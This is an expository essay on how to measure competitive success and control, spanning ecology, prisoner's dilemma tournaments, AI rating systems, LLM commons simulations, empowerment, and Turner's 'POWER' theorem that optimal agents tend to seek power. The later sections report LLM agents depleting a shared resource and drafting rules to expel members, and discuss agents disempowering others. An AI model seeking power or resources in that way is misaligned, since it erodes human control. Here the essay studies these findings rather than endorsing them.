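Two species may coexist when they compete for more than one resource. Zhang and Becks (2025), in *Mechanistic prediction of community composition across resource conditions and species richness*, tested Tilman's two conditions for coexistence. Different resources must limit the two species, and each species must consume more of the resource that limits it more. Otherwise its growth would harm its rival more than itself.

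Researchers measured how 12 species of green algae grew alone and used the results to predict the composition of 960 mixed communities. The predictions were 83.4% accurate, compared with 53.5% for random shuffling. Of the 66 possible pairs, only 8 met both conditions for coexistence when competing for nitrate and phosphorus, both of which algae need. Fifteen did when competing for nitrate and ammonium, either of which can supply nitrogen. The competition experiments lasted only 12 days, so the pair counts are calculated long-term outcomes, not observed ones.

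The ecologist Peter Chesson developed a more general test. Each species must be able to increase when it is rare and the other is well established. If both can, neither can drive the other out, because whichever becomes scarce recovers. In a simple model of two competitors, this requires

ρ < κ<sub>1</sub>/κ<sub>2</sub> < 1/ρ

where ρ is the overlap between their niches, from 0 to 1, and κ<sub>1</sub>/κ<sub>2</sub> is the ratio of their overall competitive abilities. With an overlap of 0.5, one species can be up to twice as strong as the other and both will survive. With an overlap of 0.8, the limit is 1.25 times. As the overlap approaches 1 the range shrinks to nothing, which is Hardin's case of complete competitors.

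Changing conditions can also let both species survive. Hsu reports that species can coexist in some simulations of a chemostat with a fluctuating nutrient supply, and in models of linked vessels with different nutrient levels. In the example above, species 1 does better when the resource is plentiful and species 2 when it is scarce, so a changing supply could favour each in turn.

Long-run growth cannot rank two species that coexist, since each has an average growth rate of zero. Smith and colleagues instead propose introducing each species into a population of the other, adding up its numbers over time until it dies out by chance, and comparing the two totals. A species scores higher if it establishes itself easily, lasts long and stays numerous. This measure can rank the two species, but the one with the lower score is not necessarily losing, because both may persist for a very long time.

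### Evolutionary suicide

In the chemostat the winner's population was small but stable. In evolutionary suicide, a type spreads and the population dies out as a result. Suppose that ordinary members of a population grow at a rate of 0.10 − 0.30x, where x is the share of a selfish type that harms everyone, and that selfish members grow at 0.12 − 0.30x. Both types suffer the same harm, but the selfish type always grows faster by 0.02, so selection favours it at every stage and its share keeps rising. Average growth is 0.10 − 0.28x, which turns negative once the selfish type exceeds about 36% of the population. Once it has taken over completely, the population shrinks at a rate of 0.18.

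*A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation* models soil microbes that release enzymes to break down organic matter into food that any nearby microbe can absorb. A mutant that makes less enzyme saves energy and eats as well as before, so in a single isolated site with a large population, selection always reduces enzyme production until too little food remains. In small populations, microbes that make more enzyme sometimes take over by chance. The result also depends on how much the microbes share. In the model of *How public can public goods be*, producers displace non-producers if they gain more from the part of the resource they keep for themselves than they lose by making the resource.

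The collapse can begin while the harmful type is still uncommon. *Prisoner's Dilemma in Cancer Metabolism* models a tumour in which some cells get energy inefficiently and release lactic acid. The tumour grows at first, but with the chosen parameters, the acid kills cells faster than they multiply once the acid-producing cells make up about 10% of the population.

Most of the evidence for evolutionary suicide comes from models. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* notes that it appears in many ecological models but that few researchers have looked for it in real organisms. *Approaches to Macroevolution* mentions large bodies in mammals, self-fertilisation in plants and asexual reproduction in animals as traits that selection can favour in individuals even though they raise the species' risk of extinction. A higher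 risk is not enough to show evolutionary suicide, because the species may die out for other reasons. Researchers would also need evidence that the spread of the trait itself caused the collapse.

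## Scores, ratings and stability in contests between agents

Ecologists must use field counts and experiments to work out which species is winning. The organiser of a computer tournament knows every move and score, but "winning" can still mean several things. A strategy can outscore each opponent it meets, earn the highest total score, take a growing share of a population, or stop rare alternatives from spreading once it is common.

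The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how much these can differ. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, defecting scores more whatever the other player does. When the same players meet repeatedly, they can respond to earlier moves. For instance, the strategy tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move.

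Suppose tit-for-tat plays 200 rounds against a strategy that always defects. Tit-for-tat loses the first round 5–0, and then both defect for the other 199 rounds, earning one point each per round, so always-defect wins 204 to 199.

| | Score against tit-for-tat | Score against always-defect | Average in an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 600 | 199 | 399.5 |
| Always-defect | 204 | 200 | 202 |

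Always-defect beats tit-for-tat in every match between them, but in an evenly mixed population it averages about half as many points. If each type leaves offspring in proportion to its score, as in the replicator equation with points as fitness, tit-for-tat's share rises from 50% to 66% after one generation and 82% after two.

Whether tit-for-tat spreads depends on how common it is at the start. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors gets 199 points per match, while the defectors get 200 from each other, so it cannot spread. In a large population, it needs a share of about 0.25% for its rare matches with its own kind to make up for losing the first round to each defector. Each strategy can keep out very rare invaders of the other type, so resistance to invasion does not show which is better.

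Tit-for-tat is also open to a slower kind of invasion. Players who always cooperate score 600 points against it and against each other, so their share of the population can grow by chance. Once they make up about half the population, a rare defector, who scores 1,000 points against each of them, averages more than 600 and can spread.

### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs for this game. Each of the 14 entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself, and a program that moved at random. Axelrod ranked the entries by total points, and tit-for-tat won with an average of 504 points per match.

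Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, ranked the same programs by how many opponents they outscored. Tit-for-tat came last because it outscored none. It defects only in reply to a defection, so it can never finish ahead of an opponent. It can also never finish more than 5 points behind. It won the tournament because its matches were mostly cooperative and both sides scored well. Another program outscored 12 opponents but finished in the bottom five on points.

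The correlation between the two rankings was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In a 2004 tournament of 223 programs, it was −0.45, so programs that won more matches tended to have fewer points. That tournament included random errors and let people enter several programs, so the two correlations are not directly comparable.

The tournament's format also affected which program won. Rapoport and colleagues took Axelrod's scores and split the 15 programs into three groups of five in every possible way, with the group winners meeting in a final. Tit-for-tat won 11% of these tournaments, while two other programs won 30% and 25%. Both had beaten tit-for-tat 600 to 595, the score a program gets by cooperating for 198 rounds and defecting in the last two. Tit-for-tat's original lead came largely from two "kingmaker" programs. It scored 597 points against each, while most of the other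 cooperative programs scored fewer than 450.

Tit-for-tat also won Axelrod's second tournament, which had 63 programs. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving code and ran the tournament 25,000 times, because some programs make random moves. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs and a program by Otto Borufsen won about 31%, so Borufsen's program could easily have won the original tournament with different random numbers.

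Borufsen's program mostly behaves like tit-for-tat, but it has ways of escaping mutual retaliation, and every 25 turns it checks whether its opponent seems random or hostile. These additions helped when the team gave each move a 1% chance of being flipped, and the program came tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat. In an error-free tournament of 272 strategies, it came 16th, the highest of any original entry. Machine-trained strategies took most of the places above it.

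The field in Axelrod's second tournament suited tit-for-tat. Entrants knew how the first tournament had ended, many designed their programs to work well with tit-for-tat, and players cooperated on 75% of moves. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well across diverse settings. A tournament score is therefore good evidence of how well a strategy does only against similar opponents under similar rules.

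### Zero-determinant strategies

Tit-for-tat never wins a match but can win a tournament. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, described strategies that can have the opposite problem. These "zero-determinant" strategies, named after the algebra behind them, remember only the previous round. Some of them can fix an opponent's long-run average score, whatever the opponent does. The following example holds it at 2 points per round:

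| Previous round | Opponent's payoff | Probability of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 0.99 |
| Only the opponent defected | 5 | 0.97 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 0 | 0.02 |
| Both defected | 1 | 0.01 |

This works because, if the player's last move counts as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection, the probability in the table minus that number always equals 0.01 × (2 − the opponent's payoff). For instance, after the opponent gets 5, the last move counts as 1 and the probability is 0.97. In a long match the player's rate of cooperation settles down, so these differences must average zero, which means the opponent's payoff must average 2.

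Other zero-determinant strategies are extortionate. Mutual defection gives each player 1 point per round, and a player with an extortion factor of 3 always gains three times as much above that as its opponent. The opponent's best reply is to cooperate every time, which earns it about 1.91 points per round and the extortionist about 3.73. Tit-for-tat is the special case with a factor of 1, which makes the two gains equal. Press and Dyson argue that an opponent who adapts only to raise its own score will end up maximising the extortionist's score too. An opponent who realises what is happening can refuse to go along in the hope of a better offer, though this lowers both scores.

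The argument for extortion covers only one pair of players. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, put zero-determinant strategies into populations. One opponent was Pavlov, which repeats its last move after a payoff of 3 or 5 and switches after 0 or 1. The zero-determinant strategy in the table averages about 2.455 points per round against Pavlov, which gets 2. But it scores only 2 against itself, while two Pavlov players get 3 each. In an even mix, Pavlov averages 2.5 and the zero-determinant strategy about 2.23. Pavlov stays ahead at every other mix and eventually takes over. Two extortionists do even worse together, earning only 1 point each per round.

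Zero-determinant strategies could avoid this by recognising each other and cooperating. In Adami and Hintze's example, a zero-determinant strategy with this ability displaces always-defect if it starts with more than 20% of the population. Adami and Hintze expect the advantage to be short-lived, because opponents can evolve to counter the recognition, for instance by imitating the signal it relies on.

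Extortion can succeed in very small populations, according to *From extortion to generosity* (2013). In a population of two, neither player meets a copy of itself, and only the head-to-head score matters. In larger evolving populations, generous strategies do better.

### Elo ratings

Most contests between AI systems are not repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and developers often need a single number for each competitor. Many use Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes that Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers, also uses them to rank language models.

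The first step is to turn the difference between two ratings into an expected result:

expected score of i against j = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(r<sub>j</sub> − r<sub>i</sub>)/400</sup>)

where r<sub>i</sub> and r<sub>j</sub> are the two ratings. A player rated 1600 has an expected score of about 0.76 against one rated 1400. After the game, each rating changes:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected score)

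The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is usually 16 or 32. With K at 32, the favourite gains about 8 points by winning and loses about 24 after a defeat, and the opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction. Over many games, the ratings settle where each player's expected number of wins matches its actual number.

The ratings thus reflect how much each player wins in total, and lose information about whom it beats. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that they can mispredict results that form a cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, all three moves get the same rating, so the formula gives paper a 50% chance against rock, although paper always wins. The paper reports a similar cycle among three Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version in 70% of games, the second always beat Zen, and Zen beat the first in 60%.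 The Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

Duplicate entrants can also distort ratings. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time, so all three have equal ratings. If someone then enters an exact copy of C, B gains an easy opponent and A gains a hard one. If every pair plays equally often, B's rating settles about 180 points above A's, which implies that B should beat A 74% of the time, though A still wins 99% of their games. A developer could therefore raise a model's rating by entering many copies of a rival it beats.

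### Nash averaging and α-Rank

Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging as a remedy. It rates each agent by its average log-odds of winning against a mix of agents, where a mix gives each agent a probability of being chosen to play. The method uses a mix that no other mix can beat on average. At least one always exists, and if there are several, the method uses the most even one. In the example above, the mix is one third each of A, B and C. Adding the copy of C gives the two Cs one sixth each, and every agent's rating remains zero.

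This solves the problem of exact duplicates, but it makes the verdict depend heavily on the strongest opponents. If one agent beats all the others, the mix consists of that agent alone, so only results against it count. A user who expects to meet ordinary opponents might reasonably prefer a plain average. A small change in the results can also make the mix jump from several agents to one.

A version of the method also weights tasks. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to the scores of 20 players, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari games, and the human tied for first place with the best programs of the time. The researchers concluded that the programs had seemed superior because the selection of games favoured them.

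Nash averaging works for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. α-Rank, introduced in *α-Rank* (2019), also handles more players and games in which everyone can gain. It starts with a population in which everyone uses the same strategy, and introduces a single mutant with another. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) gives the probability that the mutant's strategy takes over:

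ρ = (1 − e<sup>−αΔf</sup>) / (1 − e<sup>−αmΔf</sup>)

Here Δf is the mutant's advantage in fitness, m is the population size and α is the strength of selection. If m is 50 and αΔf is 0.1, the mutant has about a 9.6% chance of taking over. If αΔf is −0.1 instead, the chance is about 0.07%. New mutants keep arriving, and a strategy's score is the long-run fraction of time that the population uses it.

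Rock, paper and scissors each score one third, which is correct for a cycle with no winner. But adding a duplicate strategy can change the scores. With a second scissors player and strong selection, paper is replaced twice as quickly because two strategies can replace it instead of one. The long-run shares become 40% for rock, 20% for paper, and 40% for the two scissors players together.

### Groups that share a resource

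Ranking individuals can miss how well the group is doing. If several agents fish in one lake, the agent with the largest catch may have helped to empty it. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) argues that no single number can adequately track such a group, and proposes four:

- Efficiency is the group's total reward per time step.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, applied to the agents' total rewards.
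- Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards.
- Peace is the average number of agents that rivals have not "tagged", which in this game temporarily removes them from play.

Suppose two agents share a resource for ten rounds and collect 20 units in total.

| Pattern of harvest | Efficiency | Equality | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each takes 5 units in rounds 1 and 2, and nothing is left | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
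| Each takes 1 unit every round | 2 | 1 | 5.5 |
| One takes 1.8 units every round and the other 0.2 | 2 | 0.6 | 5.5 |

All three groups have the same efficiency. The group that used everything up early has a low sustainability score, and the one that divided the rewards unequally has a low equality score. But sustainability measures only when the rewards arrived, so a group that uses up the resource in the final round can still score well on it.

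GovSim, a simulation introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), measures survival more directly. Each month, for up to 12 months, five agents decide how much to take from a shared resource, such as a fishery. Each agent runs on its own instance of the same language model. Survival time is the number of months before the resource collapses, and survival rate is the share of runs that avoid collapse. The best 2024 model had a survival rate below 54%. Agents that could not communicate overused the resource by 22%. Prompting agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did added four months of survival. The models are now out of date, but researchers still use and extend the simulation.

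### Recent experiments with language models

Several tournaments in 2025 used language models in Axelrod's game. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) had models write strategies with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude, then converted these into programs. Every pair played 1,000 rounds, in some cases with a 10% chance of flipping each move. The study also examined which mixes of strategies emerged when selection favoured high scorers, because a strategy that does well in the first tournament may do badly once the strategies it exploits are gone.

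In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic chose each move themselves and gave reasons. They played against classic strategies and each other in seven tournaments, making almost 32,000 decisions. The main tournaments had a 10% or 25% chance of ending after each round, and a stress test raised this to 75%.

The chance that a match ends after each round can change which strategy scores higher. With Axelrod's payoffs and a 10% chance of ending, a player who always cooperates with a tit-for-tat opponent expects 30 points per match, while one who always defects expects 14. At 25%, the figures are 12 and 8. At 75%, they are 4 and about 5.3, so defecting earns more points. A model that cooperates at 10% and defects at 75% may simply be responding to the change in match length.

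*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) used Axelrod's payoffs and found that models won more, and by larger point margins, as the number of rounds increased. According to the paper, the prompt's wording can heavily bias the results, for instance by calling defection a great strategy. The models' training data almost certainly include descriptions of tit-for-tat, so playing this game well is weak evidence that a model would do as well in an unfamiliar one.

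Experiments in 2026 looked more closely at why groups sharing a resource fail. A collapse shows poor management only if the group could have avoided it. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) therefore compares the agents' energy use with the calculated result of a planner acting for the whole group. It describes the agents' overuse as self-defeating and a failure of coordination.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets five GovSim agents make their own rules. In each round they choose their catches, discuss rules, write them as short programs, and vote on them. A rule can fine agents, move resources between them, or remove one from the group. In the harshest of three settings, the fishery cannot support all five agents through fishing alone. The agents readily drafted rules to remove members, including some that would have saved the group,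 but almost never passed them.

Survival time alone does not settle whether a group succeeds by removing a member. A group that expels one agent may last longer and have a larger total catch, while the expelled agent gets nothing after that. Someone judging the result has to decide whether the group's survival matters more than that of each member.

In GovSim, every agent has the same right to harvest. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) drops this assumption and lets one agent take everything that remains in the shared pool. Even if that agent had the smallest catch in every round so far, it could decide whether the others have anything left to harvest.

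## Control of resources

To compare competitors by their resources, it helps to separate three notions:

- Use means consuming or occupying a resource.
- Exclusion means keeping others from it.
- Decision means determining what happens to it.

A competitor controls a resource if it decides how the resource is used and can exclude others from it, whether or not it uses the resource itself. A landlord controls a field if she decides what her tenant plants and can evict him, even if he eats most of the grain and his dog keeps the deer out.

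### Dominance among ants and termites

Wilson (1990), in *Success and Dominance in Ecosystems*, defined a clade's success as how long it lasts, and its dominance as its abundance together with the share of biomass and energy it appropriates. His main examples were the social insects, especially ants and termites.

Wilson and Bert Hölldobler set out much of the evidence in a book whose opening chapter is online as AntWiki's *The Ants Chapter 1*. In unflooded Amazonian rain forest, ants and termites make up about a third of all animal biomass, and each hectare of soil contains more than 8 million ants and 1 million termites. Together with bees and wasps, they make up over three-quarters of the insect biomass. Hölldobler and Wilson thought that social insects, above all ants, were about as abundant in most other habitats, but called this a "subjective impression". Later global counts support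 it only in part, since they imply that ants make up roughly 8% of the biomass of land arthropods and termites about a quarter.

A species' share of biomass can also differ from its share of energy. The leafcutter ants of Central and South America provide more direct evidence of control over energy, because they carry fresh leaves into chambers as deep as six metres. In one species, about ten times as much energy flowed through each square metre of nest as through the same area of forest away from the nests.

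The evidence for exclusion is more mixed. Ground-dwelling spiders and beetles are much more common on mountaintops that have few ants, such as Mount Mitchell in North Carolina, but mountaintops are also colder, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the ants. Tree-dwelling ants are a clearer case. *Prey Capture Behavior in an Arboreal African Ponerine Ant* describes large colonies that defend several neighbouring trees against other such colonies, their strongest rivals, but tolerate species with small colonies on the same trees.

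Wilson's definition covers use well, exclusion less well, and decision not at all. It also distinguishes dominance from how long a group has existed. According to *Insights into Ant Phylogeny from Mitogenomic Sampling Across All Extant Subfamilies*, ants had only a modest ecological role for their first 60 to 80 million years.

### How much plant growth people appropriate

Ecologists have a similar measure for people, called the human appropriation of net primary production, or HANPP. Net primary production is the plant material that grows in a year, after subtracting what plants burn for their own energy. It is the food supply for nearly all animals and fungi on land. The formula is

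HANPP = HANPP<sub>harv</sub> + HANPP<sub>luc</sub>

- HANPP<sub>harv</sub> is the growth that people harvest or their livestock graze, including losses and unused by-products.
- HANPP<sub>luc</sub> is the growth lost because people have converted the land, for instance from forest to fields. It is negative if the converted land grows more than natural vegetation would.

Suppose the natural vegetation on a plot would grow 10 tonnes a year. A farmer replaces it with a crop that grows 7 tonnes, and harvests 5. HANPP is the 5 tonnes harvested plus the 3 tonnes of growth lost by conversion, which makes 8 tonnes, or 80% of potential growth. The other 2 tonnes remain for other organisms. Fertiliser then raises the crop's growth to 12 tonnes and the harvest to 9. The crop now grows 2 tonnes more than the natural vegetation would, so HANPP falls to 9 − 2 = 7 tonnes, even though the farmer harvests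 80% more than before.

*A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* (Matej, Weidinger and colleagues, 2025) combines a model of natural vegetation with farming and forestry statistics to estimate that people appropriated about 19% of potential plant growth on land in 2020.

| Land use | Area (million km²) | Potential growth (million tonnes of carbon a year) | Harvest | HANPP | HANPP as share of potential |
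|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropland | 15.7 | 8,646 | 6,776 | 5,918 | 68% |
| Grazing land | 47.1 | 23,060 | 1,783 | 3,439 | 15% |
| Forestry | 19.9 | 14,510 | 1,636 | 1,636 | 11% |
| All land, including built-up land and wilderness | 131.6 | 62,348 | 10,342 | 11,727 | 19% |

Cropland covers only 12% of the land but accounts for half of all HANPP.

Earlier estimates were higher. Haberl and colleagues (2007) put HANPP at about 24% of potential growth in 2000, including vegetation that burned in fires people had caused. Krausmann and colleagues (2013) estimated that it rose from 13% in 1910 to 25% in 2005. The population roughly quadrupled over that period, so HANPP per person fell by about half. This was largely because farmers got higher yields per hectare. The studies model potential growth differently and do not count all the same losses, so the 19% for 2020 does not show that HANPP has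 since declined.

Human appropriation of net primary production (HANPP) is a better measure of what people leave for other species than of what they use. In 2020 people harvested more than twice as much carbon in Asia (3,931 million tonnes) as in Africa (1,707 million), but HANPP was only about a fifth higher (3,285 million tonnes compared with 2,692 million). Converted land in Africa grew less than natural vegetation would have, and HANPP includes this lost growth although nobody consumed it. In Asia, intensive farming raised growth so much that the harvest from cropland exceeded what natural vegetation would have produced there.

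High yields usually depend on irrigation, fertiliser and pesticides, but HANPP reflects these only through their effect on plant growth. HANPP also leaves out the oceans. A country's total does not show who consumes the products, so *Product level dataset on embodied human appropriation of net primary production* (Roux, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2023) assigns HANPP to individual products and traces them from the country that grows them to the country that consumes them.

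The most important omission from human appropriation of net primary production (HANPP) is control without use. An unlogged forest reserve may add nothing to HANPP, even though a government has decided to leave it standing and its rangers keep loggers out.

### Did wheat domesticate people?

Wheat and cattle, by contrast, use a lot of resources but control very few of them. Wheat grows on about 2.2 million square kilometres, roughly a seventh of all cropland. There are about 1.5 billion cattle, while their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in 1627. Farmers decide which cattle breed, usually castrate or slaughter most of the males, and often replace mating with artificial insemination.

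The historian Yuval Noah Harari, in *Sapiens*, argues that wheat domesticated people instead of the other way round. About 10,000 years ago wheat was a wild grass in the Middle East. People then cleared stones, weeded and carried water for it, and settled beside it, and it spread across the world. An observer who knew only which species worked and which multiplied would think wheat was in control.

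Harari is right that wheat uses land that other plants would otherwise fill, and that people do much of the work that keeps it there. People and the species they domesticate also influence each other. In populations that kept dairy animals, for example, natural selection spread gene variants that let adults digest milk.

It is harder to credit wheat with excluding its competitors, because people do the weeding and fencing that keep them out, and people can stop. In 1882 researchers at Rothamsted, an agricultural station in England, left part of a wheat field unharvested and untended. Within about four years, only a few stunted wheat plants remained. Unlike wild wheat, which scatters its own seed, domesticated wheat holds its grain on the ear until someone threshes it.

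Wheat does worst on the test of who makes the decisions. A defender of Harari could reply that people do not really decide either, because once farming had fed a larger population, no village could return to foraging without starving, and billions of people now depend on cereals. But people depend less on wheat than domesticated wheat depends on them, because they can replace it with rice, maize or potatoes and it has no substitute for them.

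Horses had the use of land as long as people wanted their labour, but they had no way to keep it once people found a substitute. The United States had roughly 25 million horses and mules around 1920, and farmers set aside large areas of land to feed them. By 1960, after tractors and cars had taken over most of their work, only about 3 million remained. Having a mind does not give an animal control either. Horses and cattle have preferences and would choose their own mates in a herd left alone, but their owners can override those choices.

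Harari's reversal is therefore a good description of who multiplied but a poor one of who controls whom. Asking what would happen if the parties' interests diverged can help distinguish control from multiplication.

### Empowerment

That question is about what an agent could do, which neither its harvest nor its numbers reveal. In 2005 the computer scientists Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed measuring it as the maximum information that an agent's actions can carry about its later states, as far as it can sense them:

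empowerment = max I(A; S)

- A is a sequence of actions, and S is what the agent senses when the sequence ends.
- I is mutual information, measured in bits. It is the amount by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about what the agent will sense.
- The maximum covers every possible way of choosing actions, so the score depends on what the agent could do, not on its habits.

If the result of each action is predictable, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can reach. For example, a robot on a square grid might be able to stay put or move one cell in any of four directions. In the open it can reach five cells in one step, so its empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> 5, or about 2.3 bits. In a corner it can reach three, which gives about 1.6 bits, and in a cell it can't leave it can reach only one, which gives zero. Unreliable actions lower empowerment.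 A two-way switch gives 1 bit if it always works, but only about half a bit if it does the opposite of what the agent intended 11% of the time.

In *Empowerment*, a later introduction to the measure, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) note that most people would say it is better to own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open. Empowerment is meant to capture this value of being prepared. It measures the influence an agent could have, whether or not the agent ever uses it.

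The weakness of empowerment is that it counts all perceptible influence equally. Klyubin and colleagues note that an animal living in total darkness would gain empowerment from being able to produce and see a flash, even if the flash had no use. Suppose a prisoner can switch ten lamps in his cell on and off separately. He can produce 1,024 patterns, which gives him 10 bits of empowerment. Most prisoners would instead choose a cell with a single switch that locks or unlocks the door, although that switch gives only 1 bit.

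One remedy is to restrict what the agent senses. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a "sensor" to select the parts of the future that count. If the sensor registers only whether the door is open, controlling the lamps adds nothing to the agent's score. But somebody has to choose the sensor, and choosing it requires a judgement about usefulness, which the original measure avoided.

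Another remedy is to name the goals directly. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares empowerment with a measure called individual power. This measure takes the probability that a person would achieve each goal on a list if she pursued it, raises each probability to a chosen power of at least 1, adds the results, and takes the base-2 logarithm. Suppose the list contains leaving the cell by evening and spending the night there. The prisoner with the door switch can achieve either, so he scores log<sub>2</sub> 2 = 1. The prisoner with the lamps can achieve only the second, so he scores log<sub>2</sub> 1 = 0, and the order of the two cells reverses.

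If someone secretly wires the door switch backwards, empowerment is still 1 bit, because each position still has a distinct result. But a prisoner who doesn't know about the rewiring will fail at whichever goal he pursues. In simulations of random environments, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that empowerment and individual power were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time. A weakness of individual power is that whoever writes the list of goals can change the ranking. For example, if the goals were lamp patterns, the first cell would win again.

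### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, avoid a fixed list by averaging over many possible goals. They represent a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state of the world. Their measure, which they write in capitals as POWER, is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

- R(s) is the reward for being in the current state, s. The formula subtracts it because the agent is already there and cannot change it.
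- V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards if it acts perfectly.
- γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of a reward one step later compared with the same reward now.
- The average covers reward functions drawn from a chosen distribution, and the factor in front turns the total into a reward per step.

Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end gets the same reward forever. That reward is 1/2 on average, so the agent's POWER is 1/2. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to a second state and remain there, it picks the better of two random numbers. The better one is 2/3 on average, so the agent's POWER is 2/3. With three such options, its POWER would be 3/4.

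The result depends on the distribution of goals. If every goal in the distribution rewarded only the dead end, the dead end would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues address this by swapping which states get which rewards. When one state offers all the options of another and more, it has more POWER in at least half of the rearrangements where the two states' POWER differs. This is a strong result about possible goals, but it counts every rearrangement equally, while people and evolution may produce some goals far more often than others.

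POWER also assumes perfect play, so it counts options that an agent would never find. A lottery player could pick the winning numbers, but few people would say that the player has the power to win. Turner and colleagues give the example of two rooms, each with an astronomical number of possible actions. In the left room, half the actions lead to one final state and half to another. In the right room, one action leads to a third state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. With random rewards and a very patient agent, the left room has a POWER of 2/3 and the right room 3/4. But an agent that searches by trial and error will almost certainly find only the fifth state in the right room, which is worth 1/2 on average, so the left room is better for that agent. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version of POWER based on what an agent actually knows how to do.

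More POWER is not always worth having. In another of the paper's examples, one route leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and a second leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the second route is the best choice for two-thirds of goals. The first route keeps more options open, but it is a detour for those goals.

Neither empowerment nor POWER measures exclusion directly. Other agents count only as part of the environment, so an agent's score can be high either because it can keep them out or because they happen to leave it alone. Turner and colleagues say that it is not yet formally understood when agents that seek POWER will tend to disempower others.

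### The power of nations

Measures of national power have a related problem, because a government cannot freely use everything within its borders. The Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC, comes from the Correlates of War project, which collects data on states and their conflicts. For each of six quantities, it takes a country's share of the total for all states:

- population
- urban population
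- iron and steel production
- energy consumption
- military spending
- military personnel

The index is the average of the six shares. In the mid-nineteenth century Britain produced around half of the world's iron, which would add about 8 percentage points to its score. China had about a third of the world's people, which would add nearly 6 points. China's population thus raises its score substantially, even if most of those people produced little more than they needed to live.

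The political scientist Michael Beckley (2018), in *The Power of Nations*, objects that such indices count a country's gross resources. A country must feed, govern and police its people, and it can use only what remains against a rival. As a rough measure of these net resources, he multiplies gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, by GDP per head.

Nineteenth-century China and Britain are a good test because Britain defeated China in the Opium Wars of 1839–42 and 1856–60, the second time with France. The table uses estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison, in 1990 dollars adjusted for differences in prices. The last row shows a second estimate of net resources, which subtracts $400 per person for subsistence.

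| | China, 1820 | Britain, 1820 | China, 1870 | Britain, 1870 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population (millions) | 381 | 21 | 358 | 31 |
| GDP ($ billion) | 229 | 36 | 190 | 100 |
| GDP per head ($) | 600 | 1,706 | 530 | 3,190 |
| GDP × GDP per head (China in 1820 = 100) | 100 | 45 | 73 | 233 |
| GDP above subsistence ($ billion) | 76 | 28 | 47 | 88 |

In 1870 China still had nearly twice Britain's GDP, but Britain was more than three times as powerful by Beckley's measure and had almost twice as much output above subsistence. GDP misleads here because about three-quarters of China's output kept its population alive, compared with about an eighth of Britain's. The Chinese government could not easily direct even the rest. It collected little of it in taxes, and it had spent 1850 to 1864 fighting the Taiping Rebellion, one of the deadliest civil wars in history.

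Beckley's measure fits the first war less well. By Maddison's figures, China was ahead on it in 1820, and the two countries were almost level in 1850, eight years after Britain had won. The Chinese figures are rough reconstructions, so the date when Britain overtook China is uncertain. Britain also had advantages that no measure of national output includes, such as steam-powered warships that could attack coastal cities and travel up rivers.

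Beckley's measure can also understate a country's power. GDP times GDP per head equals GDP squared divided by population, so adding a large, poor population can lower a country's score even if its GDP rises. If Britain's figures for 1870 included India, its GDP would more than double, but its score would fall by about 40%. Yet Indian soldiers fought for Britain in both Opium Wars, and opium grown in India helped to pay for British rule there. The measure treats every additional person as a cost to the state, but an empire can take soldiers and revenue from people whose welfare it largely neglects.

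## Persistence over time

A competitor can control many resources and still die out soon afterwards. Wilson distinguished dominance from success, which he measured by how long a clade lasts. Desmond and Ramsey note that he thought both words were risky because they carry so much Western cultural history. He also observed that biologists sometimes use them interchangeably.

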